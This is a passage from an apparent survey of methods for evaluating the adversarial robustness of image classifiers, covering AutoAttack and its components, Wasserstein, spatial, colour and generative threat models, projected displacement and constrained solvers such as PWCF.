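If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the other probabilities round to zero and the whole gradient becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction, so the model is no more robust. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 give the true class a probability of about 0.72, but multiplying them by 1,000 makes that probability round to 1. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that nearly all the entries of the gradient were zero. When they divided the scores by a constant, PGD gave a much more accurate estimate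 of the model's robustness.

The margin loss avoids this rounding problem, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. ("Logits" is another word for the scores.) It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ is the highest score, z₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. For scores of 5, 4 and 1 with the true class on top, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and it is still −0.25 when all the scores are a thousand times larger. It becomes positive only when the classifier errs.

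Across the 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.5 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with a well-chosen version of PGD, depending on the loss. For individual models, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower. On models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

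A further gain came from aiming at one wrong class at a time. The targeted version of DLR replaces the highest-scoring wrong class in the numerator with a chosen class t, and adjusts the denominator so that the loss cannot become constant:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

Croce and Hein ran the targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy than five random restarts of the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST, by up to 12.5 points.

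### FAB and the minimum-radius problem

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss inside a fixed ball. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) builds on the formula for the distance from an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary. FAB treats the network as linear near the current image, finds the nearest misclassified point under that approximation, moves towards it, and repeats.

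In the linear approximation, the boundary between the true class y and a wrong class l is a hyperplane. Its distance from the current image is

|f_l − f_y| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_y‖_q,

where the ℓq norm is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. This is the same calculation that gave the radii of the two-pixel classifier. FAB picks the nearest hyperplane and computes two projections onto it within the pixel limits, one from the current image and one from the original. The next image is a weighted average of the two, pushed slightly past the hyperplane. The projection from the original keeps the search from drifting away. An earlier attack called DeepFool lacked it and usually went farther than necessary.

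Whenever the classifier gets the new image wrong, FAB records the distance if it is the smallest so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, following the decision boundary in search of nearer points. A short final search along the line between the best point and the original removes any excess distance.

FAB needs no step size, and rescaling the scores does not affect it. But it needs the gradient of every class score at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes. The version in AutoAttack therefore considers only the boundary with one target class at a time.

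### Square Attack and random search

PGD, and sometimes FAB, can fail against a model with masked gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. It runs a random search, proposing one random change to the input at a time and keeping it only if it lowers the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

The method depends on good proposals. For ℓ∞, Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide that shift each colour value up or down by ε. Each later proposal picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets all the values in the square to the top of their allowed range or all to the bottom. Each value in the square then differs from the original by the full ε, unless the pixel limits prevent it. The squares begin large and shrink on a fixed schedule. If a tenth of a 32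 × 32 image is to change, the square is about 10 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because networks that process images with small sliding filters are especially sensitive to them.

Under ℓ2, all squares share one budget, so increasing the perturbation in one leaves less for the others. The ℓ2 version therefore selects two windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget in the other.

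### AutoAttack and the 2020 results

AutoAttack combines these methods into a fixed sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in a single run.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for nine target classes.
3. Targeted FAB, also for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run, which may be too few for some images. Each attack runs only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

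In their 2020 paper, Croce and Hein ran this sequence on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Of the 49 models that make no random choices, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for 8 of those. The one model whose accuracy did not fall was originally evaluated with 180 restarts of PGD, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with much less computation. For classifiers that do make random choices, Croce and Hein used an adapted sequence that averages over repeated runs, and 7 of 9 results fell by more than 10 points.

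The table shows five of the 49 models, each labelled with the name of its paper's first author. It gives the percentage of test images that each model still classified correctly under each attack.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
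| Madry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Each attack does badly on at least one model. The cross-entropy attack left Pang's model with 89% accuracy, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's model, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, whereas Square Attack reduced it to about 20%. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

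The MNIST row fits poorly with the argument that PGD can represent all practical attacks. Madry and colleagues had found that their models resisted gradient-free attacks much better than gradient-based ones. But on their MNIST model, a later gradient-free attack found more adversarial examples than either version of Auto-PGD.

Most of the large corrections were to unusual defences. Models with ordinary adversarial training typically lost a few points, as Madry's did. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

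### What each part contributes

AutoAttack is still the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but evaluators often shorten it. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what they lose by running the sequence one part at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under ℓ∞, one robust model misclassified 28.6% of the images after the first run of Auto-PGD, including those it already got wrong without an attack. The targeted runs raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, though they increased the computation from about 1,440 passes through the network per image to about 6,680. Two other robust models showed the same pattern.

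On a fourth model, which had gradient masking, Square Attack broke roughly another 10% of the images. An evaluator can therefore safely drop it only if they know that the model's gradients aren't masked, which is one of the things the test is supposed to check.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, uses a shortened evaluation that omits FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and covers a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than on RobustBench. This difference is harmless when every model in a comparison is evaluated the same way, but it is nearly as large as the gap of about 0.6 points between the first two models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking.

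### Later improvements

Robey and colleagues, whose example showed how maximising cross-entropy can lead to the wrong image, use a simpler loss in BETA, short for "best targeted attack". BETA maximises the margin z_j − z_y separately for each wrong class j. On CIFAR-10 it runs nine searches and returns the perturbation with the largest margin. If every search found its exact maximum, BETA would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. In practice, each search uses a projected gradient method and can stop at a local maximum.

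On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps and one start was nearly as strong as AutoAttack, leaving robust accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher. Auto-PGD with targeted losses, also limited to 30 steps, did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine. The benefit seems to come mainly from treating the wrong classes separately, which both attacks do.

Other researchers have changed the composition of the ensemble. Adaptive-AA tunes the settings of AutoAttack's parts automatically, and AutoAE sets the number of iterations for each attack at one budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven attacks for the minimum-radius problem. All seven can aim at a chosen target class, and five can also restart from random points. One of the seven is a new form of Auto-PGD that shrinks the ball after each success and enlarges it after each failure. A greedy procedure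 allocates computation to whichever attack improves the results most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

| Norm | Models on which the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean reduction in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
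| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

These figures are for the standard budgets and 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ2, the ensemble also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models with 4,000 queries, whereas AutoAttack used up to about 7,000. On one ImageNet model, the full ensemble lowered the ℓ2 accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger with fewer queries. The new ensembles use only gradient-based attacks, so they do not reliably test models with gradient masking.

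### Where the attacks depend on the norm

The losses depend only on the classifier's scores, so they work with any distance. The searches are harder to transfer, because PGD uses the shape of the ball both to choose a direction and to project back into the ball. The direction is the lesser problem, since any direction that raises the loss can make progress. But without a projection, PGD cannot return to the allowed set after a step leaves it. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the projection is a short calculation that takes little computation compared with the gradient.

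If a second neural network measures the distance instead, as with most perceptual distances, the allowed set can have a complicated, non-convex shape. Finding its nearest point to u is then a hard optimisation problem, which PGD would have to solve after every step. Liang and colleagues note that the projection has no formula for most distances other than the three standard norms.

FAB has the same difficulty at a different step. It can still replace the decision boundary with a hyperplane, because that approximation depends only on the classifier. It must then find the nearest point on the hyperplane under the chosen distance, within the pixel limits, and it has a fast way to do this only for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

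Square Attack is efficient because its proposals use nearly the whole budget, and Andriushchenko and colleagues needed different designs for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Rejecting random proposals outside the allowed set would so not be enough to adapt the attack efficiently to another distance. An attack for another distance therefore has to approximate the projection or do without one, as PWCF does by using a general constrained solver.

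## Threat models built on other distances or on image transformations

ℓp balls leave out many harmless changes, such as a slight rotation or a different tint. Researchers have therefore built threat models around other distances, or around a particular transformation with limits on its settings. Each needs its own attack, because the standard attacks rely on the shape of an ℓp ball.

### Moving pixel mass

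Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, limit perturbations by their Wasserstein distance. This treats the brightness of each pixel as an amount of mass and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into another. A transport plan Π lists the amount Πᵢⱼ that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

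W(x, x′) = the minimum, over plans Π ≥ 0, of the sum of ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ,

where row i of Π must add up to xᵢ and column j to x′ⱼ. Wong and colleagues scale each image so that its total mass is 1. Moving 10% of the mass by one pixel then costs 0.1, and so does moving 5% of it by two pixels. Mass can move only within its own colour channel.

Wong and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein distance naturally covers shifts, rotations and distortions, but how large these can be depends on the radius. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves the average position of its mass by one pixel, so the shifted image is at a distance of at least 1 from the original. Their main CIFAR-10 result uses a radius of 0.1, which lets the attack shift small parts of an image by a pixel but not the whole image.

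The cost and the conditions are linear in Π, so the Wasserstein ball is convex. Projecting onto it is still difficult, because there is no formula for the projection and the plan for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has about a million entries (1,024 × 1,024). Wong and colleagues simplify the problem by letting mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, which leaves 25 entries per pixel, and by adding an entropy term, which favours spreading the mass over many routes. The projection then reduces to a series of simple updates similar to Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method for computing transport plans. The result lies inside the ball but is usually not the nearest allowed point.

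PGD with this approximate projection reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. A network trained against the attack kept 76% accuracy.

### Stronger Wasserstein attacks

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error of the approximate projection. They took two random vectors at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The projected point should have been at distance 0.5, but it was between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the approximate projection still pulled it in to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56. In an attack, this pull towards the original image recurs at every iteration and can cancel small gradient steps.

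Wu and colleagues search over transport plans instead of images and project exactly. With a fixed penalty λ on transport, the projection splits into a separate small problem for each pixel, which they solve by sorting. If the resulting plan exceeds the transport budget, they raise λ, and otherwise they lower it. Each round halves the interval of possible values, and about 15 rounds are enough. The exact ℓ1 projection also reduces to finding a single number in this way.

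Their second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each iteration it replaces the loss with a linear approximation, finds the best allowed plan for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards that plan. Because the allowed set is convex, every point along the way is also allowed.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.005, the older attack reduced accuracy to 85.7% with its published settings and to 65.6% with the best settings Wu and colleagues found. Exact projection reduced it to 3.4% and Frank–Wolfe to 3.7%. An evaluator using only the older attack would have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

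The entropy term also makes Wasserstein perturbations follow the shapes in an image, which Wong and colleagues had attributed to the threat model itself. Wu and colleagues found that with little or no entropy term, the perturbations were sparse and moved only a few pixels. When they increased the term, the perturbations followed the shapes again.

The original Wasserstein threat model scales each image to a total mass of 1 before measuring distance, so it does not count uniform dimming as a change. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided every pixel value in the MNIST test images by 30. The dimmed images were at distance zero from the originals, but a network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. Hu and colleagues therefore require attacks to keep an image's total mass the same.

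Pixel limits cause a further problem, because mass that moves onto a bright pixel can push its value above 1. Clipping the value destroys the excess mass and can take the image out of the ball. Hu and colleagues found that clipped images from a strong attack exceeded the budget by 50% on average. They build the pixel limits into the projection, while Wu and colleagues repair the final image. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues' strongest attack left 42.6% accuracy before the repair and 63.4% after it. Such mistakes make a model look less robust than it is, because they count images that the threat model forbids as successful attacks.

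Hu and colleagues also took larger steps and followed the gradient instead of its sign. At one radius, Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 82% accuracy under the original attack, 55% with larger steps, and 20% with both changes.

Certification is harder in a Wasserstein ball than in an ℓp ball. Many methods start from the range of values that each pixel can take and follow these ranges through the network. Even in a small Wasserstein ball, a perturbation can push almost any single pixel to its extreme values by emptying it into its neighbours or filling it from them. Wong and colleagues therefore conclude that the resulting bounds are useless.

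### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, study a threat model with only three settings: an angle θ, a horizontal shift a and a vertical shift b. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b).

The threat model allows rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The program interpolates pixels that land between grid positions and fills empty corners with black.

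The allowed images form a curved, three-dimensional surface in the space of all images. This surface is not convex, because averaging two rotated copies of an image gives a double exposure rather than another rotated copy. But an attack can search over the three settings directly. The allowed settings form a box, so projection only requires clipping each setting to its range. The interpolation is differentiable, so the attack can also compute gradients with respect to the settings.

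Even so, gradient search did badly. The table compares it with simpler methods on networks with standard training and gives the accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
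| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attack using 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random transformation. Trying ten random transformations was far stronger, and trying every combination of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles was stronger still.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the settings to find out why. The surface has many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives little guidance. They suspect that having only three settings to adjust makes the problem worse. A search over thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that still raises the loss, but a search over three settings may not.

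The small number of settings also keeps the grid small enough to search. A grid with just two values for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image would have 2³⁰⁷² points. Adding even three more settings (scale, shear and brightness) with ten values each would increase the number of transformations from 775 to 775,000.

A grid can still miss an error between two of its points, so grid search gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that grid search beats gradient methods for rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly, so the bound appears to be close to the true value.

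Transforming an image also cuts off some of its content at the edges, which might explain the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on images with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view. The grid search still reduced its accuracy to 6.6%.

### Smooth warps

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move by a different amount. Their attack assigns each pixel i of the new image a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) and computes its value by interpolating between the four pixels nearest the displaced position in the original. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image therefore has 2,048 displacement parameters, far too many for a grid search.

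To keep the warp smooth, the attack minimises

L_adv + τ L_flow.

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards a chosen wrong class. The second sums, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, the length of the difference between their displacements. The weight τ balances the two terms. Xiao and colleagues minimise the weighted sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that estimates the function's curvature from past gradients.

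The warp attack made two standard networks put CIFAR-10 images in the chosen wrong class, with success rates of 99.6% and 98.8%. Gradients thus worked well with 2,048 settings, although they failed with three. The comparison isn't exact, because the warp attack has no fixed budget.

That difference also limits what the success rates mean. A penalty discourages rough warps but does not rule them out, so there is no clearly defined allowed set and no robust accuracy to report. The penalty also misses some large changes. If every pixel has the same displacement, all the differences are zero, and so is the penalty, however far the image shifts.

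Xiao and colleagues therefore asked 93 people to judge the results. They showed participants pairs of ImageNet-style pictures, an original and its warped copy, for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped copy in 47% of 2,740 judgements, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. This is good evidence that the warps look natural, but participants did not have to say what the pictures showed, so a realistic picture of a different object could in principle pass the same test.

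### Changing colours

Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes threat models in which a single function f is applied to every part of the input, producing (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). An ordinary ℓp attack instead adds a separate number to each value. In their attack, ReColorAdv, f takes the colour of a pixel and returns a new colour.

Two pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour. A uniform change is harder to notice than scattered noise, so the threat model can allow larger changes, such as darkening the whole picture. But f needs limits, because in a photograph where almost no two pixels have exactly the same colour, an unrestricted f could change each pixel independently. The threat model would then be no stricter than an ordinary one.

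The shape of the allowed set depends on how the attack describes f. If the attack stores an adjustable output for each of a few reference colours and interpolates between them, the new image is a linear function of those outputs. When each output is limited to a fixed range, the allowed images form a convex set, and the attack can project by clipping the outputs. ReColorAdv can also work in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. The conversion from CIELUV to ordinary pixel values is nonlinear, so the set of allowed images may no longer be convex, but clipping the outputs still works.

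Combining ReColorAdv with other attacks reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.6%. This figure does not measure how much the colour changes contributed on their own.

The main risk with this family is that colour can help define a class. If an attack turns a lemon green, a classifier that predicts "lime" may be right. The limits on f therefore have to depend on the classes involved, because a limit that preserves the correct label for cars may be too loose for fruit.

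### Changes made by a generative model

A generative model allows a much wider range of changes. It turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture G(z). An attacker can look for a code z₀ that reproduces the original image, then search nearby codes for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The allowed set might be all pictures G(z) with ‖z − z₀‖₂ ≤ ε. Small changes to z can alter the pose, lighting or background while the picture stays realistic. Chen and colleagues' AdvDiffuser (2023) creates natural-looking adversarial examples with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps.

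Projection is easy in this example because the codes form an ordinary ℓ2 ball, although the pictures form a curved set whose shape depends on the generator. The search can reach only pictures that the generator can produce, and G(z₀) may differ slightly from the original photograph. With a diffusion model, the gradient can also take a lot of computation, since it has to pass back through many steps.

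The greater difficulty is that a small change in the code can change what the picture shows. Pixel distance does not detect this, and a second classifier would be a poor check because it may make the same mistakes as the first. People therefore have to name the object in each picture, as in Sharif and colleagues' sorting experiment, and not only say whether the picture looks real.

An attack is guaranteed to give an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every successful example belongs to the allowed set. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, an attack changes its answer on 60 of them, and human reviewers find that 15 of those 60 altered images now show something else. Without this review, the evaluator would report a robust accuracy of 40%. Only 45 of the altered images are valid adversarial examples, so the correct upper bound is 55%, and the true value could be lower,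 such as 50%. The evaluator should attack the other 15 images again, because valid adversarial examples may exist for some of them.

### Projected displacement

Projected displacement avoids the need for human labels by using training images to estimate which changes are dangerous. Muthukumar and colleagues begin with an ideal version. They call a direction unsafe at an image x if moving far enough along it produces a valid image with a different true label. Let u be an unsafe direction of length 1, and let g(x, u) be the distance from x at which the label first changes. The ideal score of a perturbation δ is

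the maximum over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u. A perturbation that takes an image into another class always scores more than 1. A classifier that labels every image correctly is therefore fully robust at a budget of 1, which an ℓp budget does not guarantee.

Nobody knows the true label of every possible image, so the practical version relies on examples. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues choose 50 varied training images from each class. Each image x̃ from a class other than that of x gives an unsafe direction, u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂. They do not know where the label changes on the way to x̃, so they assume it happens at a fraction β of the distance and set β to 1/2. The score becomes

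d(x, δ) = the maximum over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂).

In a two-pixel example, the only image of another class is x + (4, 0). The unsafe direction is (1, 0), and with β = 1/2 the denominator is 2. The changes (1, 3) and (3, 1) are equally long, but the first moves 1 unit towards the other image and scores 0.5, while the second moves 3 units and scores 1.5. At a budget of 1, only the first of these is allowed. The change (−3, 1) leads away from the other image and scores 0.

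Each unsafe direction limits how far a perturbation can go that way:

⟨δ, u⟩ ≤ ε β‖x̃ − x‖₂.

The perturbations that satisfy one such limit form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The allowed set is the intersection of all these half-spaces, nearly 50,000 of them for ImageNet, so it is convex, but it can be unbounded. In the two-pixel example, a budget of 1 requires only that δ₁ be at most 2, so only the pixel limits restrict the second pixel.

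Doubling a perturbation doubles its score, so multiplying any δ that scores too high by ε/d(x, δ) quickly returns it to the allowed set. For more accuracy, Muthukumar and colleagues repeatedly project δ onto the half-space it violates most. They call this an exact projection, but in general it leads to an allowed point that may not be the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, which Wu and colleagues tried for the Wasserstein ball, does find the nearest point but can be slow.

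Two variants use extra information about the task. The first counts only the pixels of the main object, as identified by an image-segmentation model. In one example, a corruption of the background scores 1.4 under the ordinary version and 0 under this variant. The second gives higher scores to changes towards similar classes. Changing a picture of a hound towards another breed therefore uses more of the budget than a similar change towards a fire engine, so a classifier only has to withstand smaller changes towards the other breed.

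### The corruption experiment

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the score separates harmless changes from harmful ones. For harmless changes, they applied 150 corruptions to each of 5,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the scores. The corruptions covered 30 styles, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. For harmful changes, they used the differences between pairs of validation images from different classes.

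Many harmless corruptions had ℓ∞ norms as large as those of the harmful changes, so any ℓ∞ budget that excluded the harmful changes also excluded several harmless corruptions. A budget on projected displacement could exclude the harmful changes and keep most of the harmless corruptions. DreamSim, a perceptual distance trained on human judgements, did about as well.

The scores for one picture of a lionfish show the method's strength and weakness. All the corruptions are at the highest of the five levels.

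| Change to the lionfish picture | ℓ∞ norm | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change to another class | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 |

Gaussian noise is almost as large as the change of class under ℓ∞, but less than a sixth as large under projected displacement. Brightening, fog and snow all score above 1, so a budget of 1 excludes them even though the picture still shows a lionfish. These corruptions brighten or fade large areas, which probably brings the picture's pixel values closer to those of some brighter or paler images of other classes.

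The experiment also favours the method because the harmful changes it tests and the unsafe directions that define the score are both differences between whole photographs. An attacker might instead change the class with a small edit that points towards none of the stored images, like the few strokes that turn one handwritten digit into another. The experiment does not test whether projected displacement would give such an edit a high score.

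### RobustBench models under the combined limit

Muthukumar and colleagues then evaluated six ImageNet models from RobustBench. They set the ℓ∞ budget at 16/255, four times the leaderboard's limit, and compared ordinary ℓ∞ robust accuracy with accuracy under a combined threat model. The combined threat model allows a perturbation only if its ℓ∞ norm and its projected displacement are both at most 16/255.

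| Model | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under the combined threat model |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Accuracy is higher for every model under the combined threat model. The combined set lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so exact robust accuracy cannot be lower under it than under the full ball. Muthukumar and colleagues read the increase as a sign that the combined threat model removes harmful perturbations, but the increase alone does not show this, because removing perturbations at random could also raise accuracy.

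The budget of 16/255 is also very strict for projected displacement. It is about 0.063, far below 1, the value that has a meaning in the theory. With β = 1/2, a perturbation within this budget can move an image only about 3% of the way towards any stored image of another class.

The attack is a more serious problem. Muthukumar and colleagues ran standard AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ ball and then projected the finished perturbations into the smaller set. AutoAttack searched without the second limit, and no further search followed the projection. A projected perturbation may no longer fool the model even when another allowed perturbation would.

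This can happen even with the linear two-pixel classifier from the first section, whose score of 0.5 falls by 3 for each unit taken from the first pixel and by 4 for each unit taken from the second. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 and a second rule says that the two pixels may fall by at most 0.14 in total. The best ℓ∞ attack is (−0.1, −0.1), which violates the second rule. Projecting it gives (−0.07, −0.07), which lowers the score by 0.49, to 0.01, so the classifier is still correct. But (−0.04, −0.1) satisfies both rules and lowers the score by 0.52, to −0.02, so the classifier makes an error. An attack that applied both rules throughout its search could have found this perturbation.

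The figures in the right-hand column are therefore upper bounds that may be far too high. XCiT-L12, for example, is last under ℓ∞ but ranks above ViT-S-ConvStem under the combined threat model. This may reflect a real difference between the models, or XCiT-L12's perturbations may have still fooled it after projection less often. The two variants of projected displacement gave accuracies within a point or so of the ordinary version's, and the same doubt applies to that result. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the threat model often give lower and more accurate figures, and they invite other researchers to develop them.

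## A general solver for arbitrary distances

An attack can enforce every rule of a threat model throughout its search without a projection, by treating the fixed-budget problem as an ordinary constrained optimisation problem and passing it to a general solver. The evaluator supplies the loss, the distance and the budget, and the solver computes the steps. Liang, Liang and colleagues took this approach in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) with PWCF (PyGRANSO with constraint folding). Their longer 2023 paper extended PWCF to the minimum-radius problem.

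### What PyGRANSO requires

PyGRANSO is a program for problems of the form

minimise g(x′) subject to cᵢ(x′) ≤ 0 for every i.

For the fixed-budget problem, g is the negative loss, and the constraints are d(x, x′) − ε ≤ 0 and the pixel limits. For the minimum-radius problem, g is the distance, and one constraint requires the model to make an error.

Well-known solvers such as Knitro and IPOPT assume that all these functions have continuous gradients. Robustness problems often violate that assumption, because the ℓ∞ norm has a kink wherever two pixel changes tie for the largest, and a ReLU has one at zero. PyGRANSO needs only continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points without a gradient take up no volume. This condition covers ordinary networks, every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 and most perceptual distances. It excludes ℓ0, which jumps as soon as a pixel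 changes.

The original solver, GRANSO, ran in MATLAB and required users to derive gradients by hand, which is impractical for a deep network. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) describes the version for PyTorch, a machine-learning library that computes gradients automatically. In one example, attacking a classifier under a perceptual distance takes fewer than ten lines of code, not counting the code for the classifier, the loss and the distance.

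### One iteration of the solver

Curtis, Mitchell and Overton (2016), in *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization and its evaluation*, set out the algorithm. It combines the objective and the constraints in a penalty function,

φ(x′; μ) = μ g(x′) + v(x′), where v(x′) is the sum of max(cᵢ(x′), 0) over all i.

The second term, v, is the constraint violation, which is zero exactly when x′ obeys every rule. The positive number μ sets the weight of the objective. An iteration then runs as follows:

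1. **Quadratic subproblem.** The solver replaces g and each cᵢ with linear approximations around the current point. It finds the step h that minimises μ∇g·h + the sum of max(cᵢ + ∇cᵢ·h, 0) + ½hᵀHh, where the matrix H estimates the curvature of φ.
2. **Penalty steering.** If h promises too small a reduction in the violation, the solver computes a reference step with μ = 0, which ignores the objective. It then lowers μ until the new step promises at least a set fraction of the reduction that the reference step offers.
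3. **Line search.** The solver tries different lengths along h until φ has fallen enough and its slope has flattened enough.
4. **Stopping test.** The solver stops if the new point is nearly stationary and its constraint violation is below a tolerance.
5. **Quasi-Newton update.** Otherwise, the solver revises H using the change in the gradient of φ between the old point and the new one. This rule, called BFGS after its four inventors, needs no second derivatives.

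A one-variable problem shows what steering does. Suppose the task is to maximise z subject to z ≤ 1, the search is at z = 1.5, and H is 1. With μ = 2, the subproblem gives a step of +1, which moves z further above the limit. With μ = 1 the step is 0, and with μ = 0.5 it is −0.5, which brings z to the limit. The reference step is also −0.5, so halving μ twice is enough. If μ stayed at 2, the penalty function would equal −z − 1 for every z above 1, and the solver could lower it forever by increasing z.

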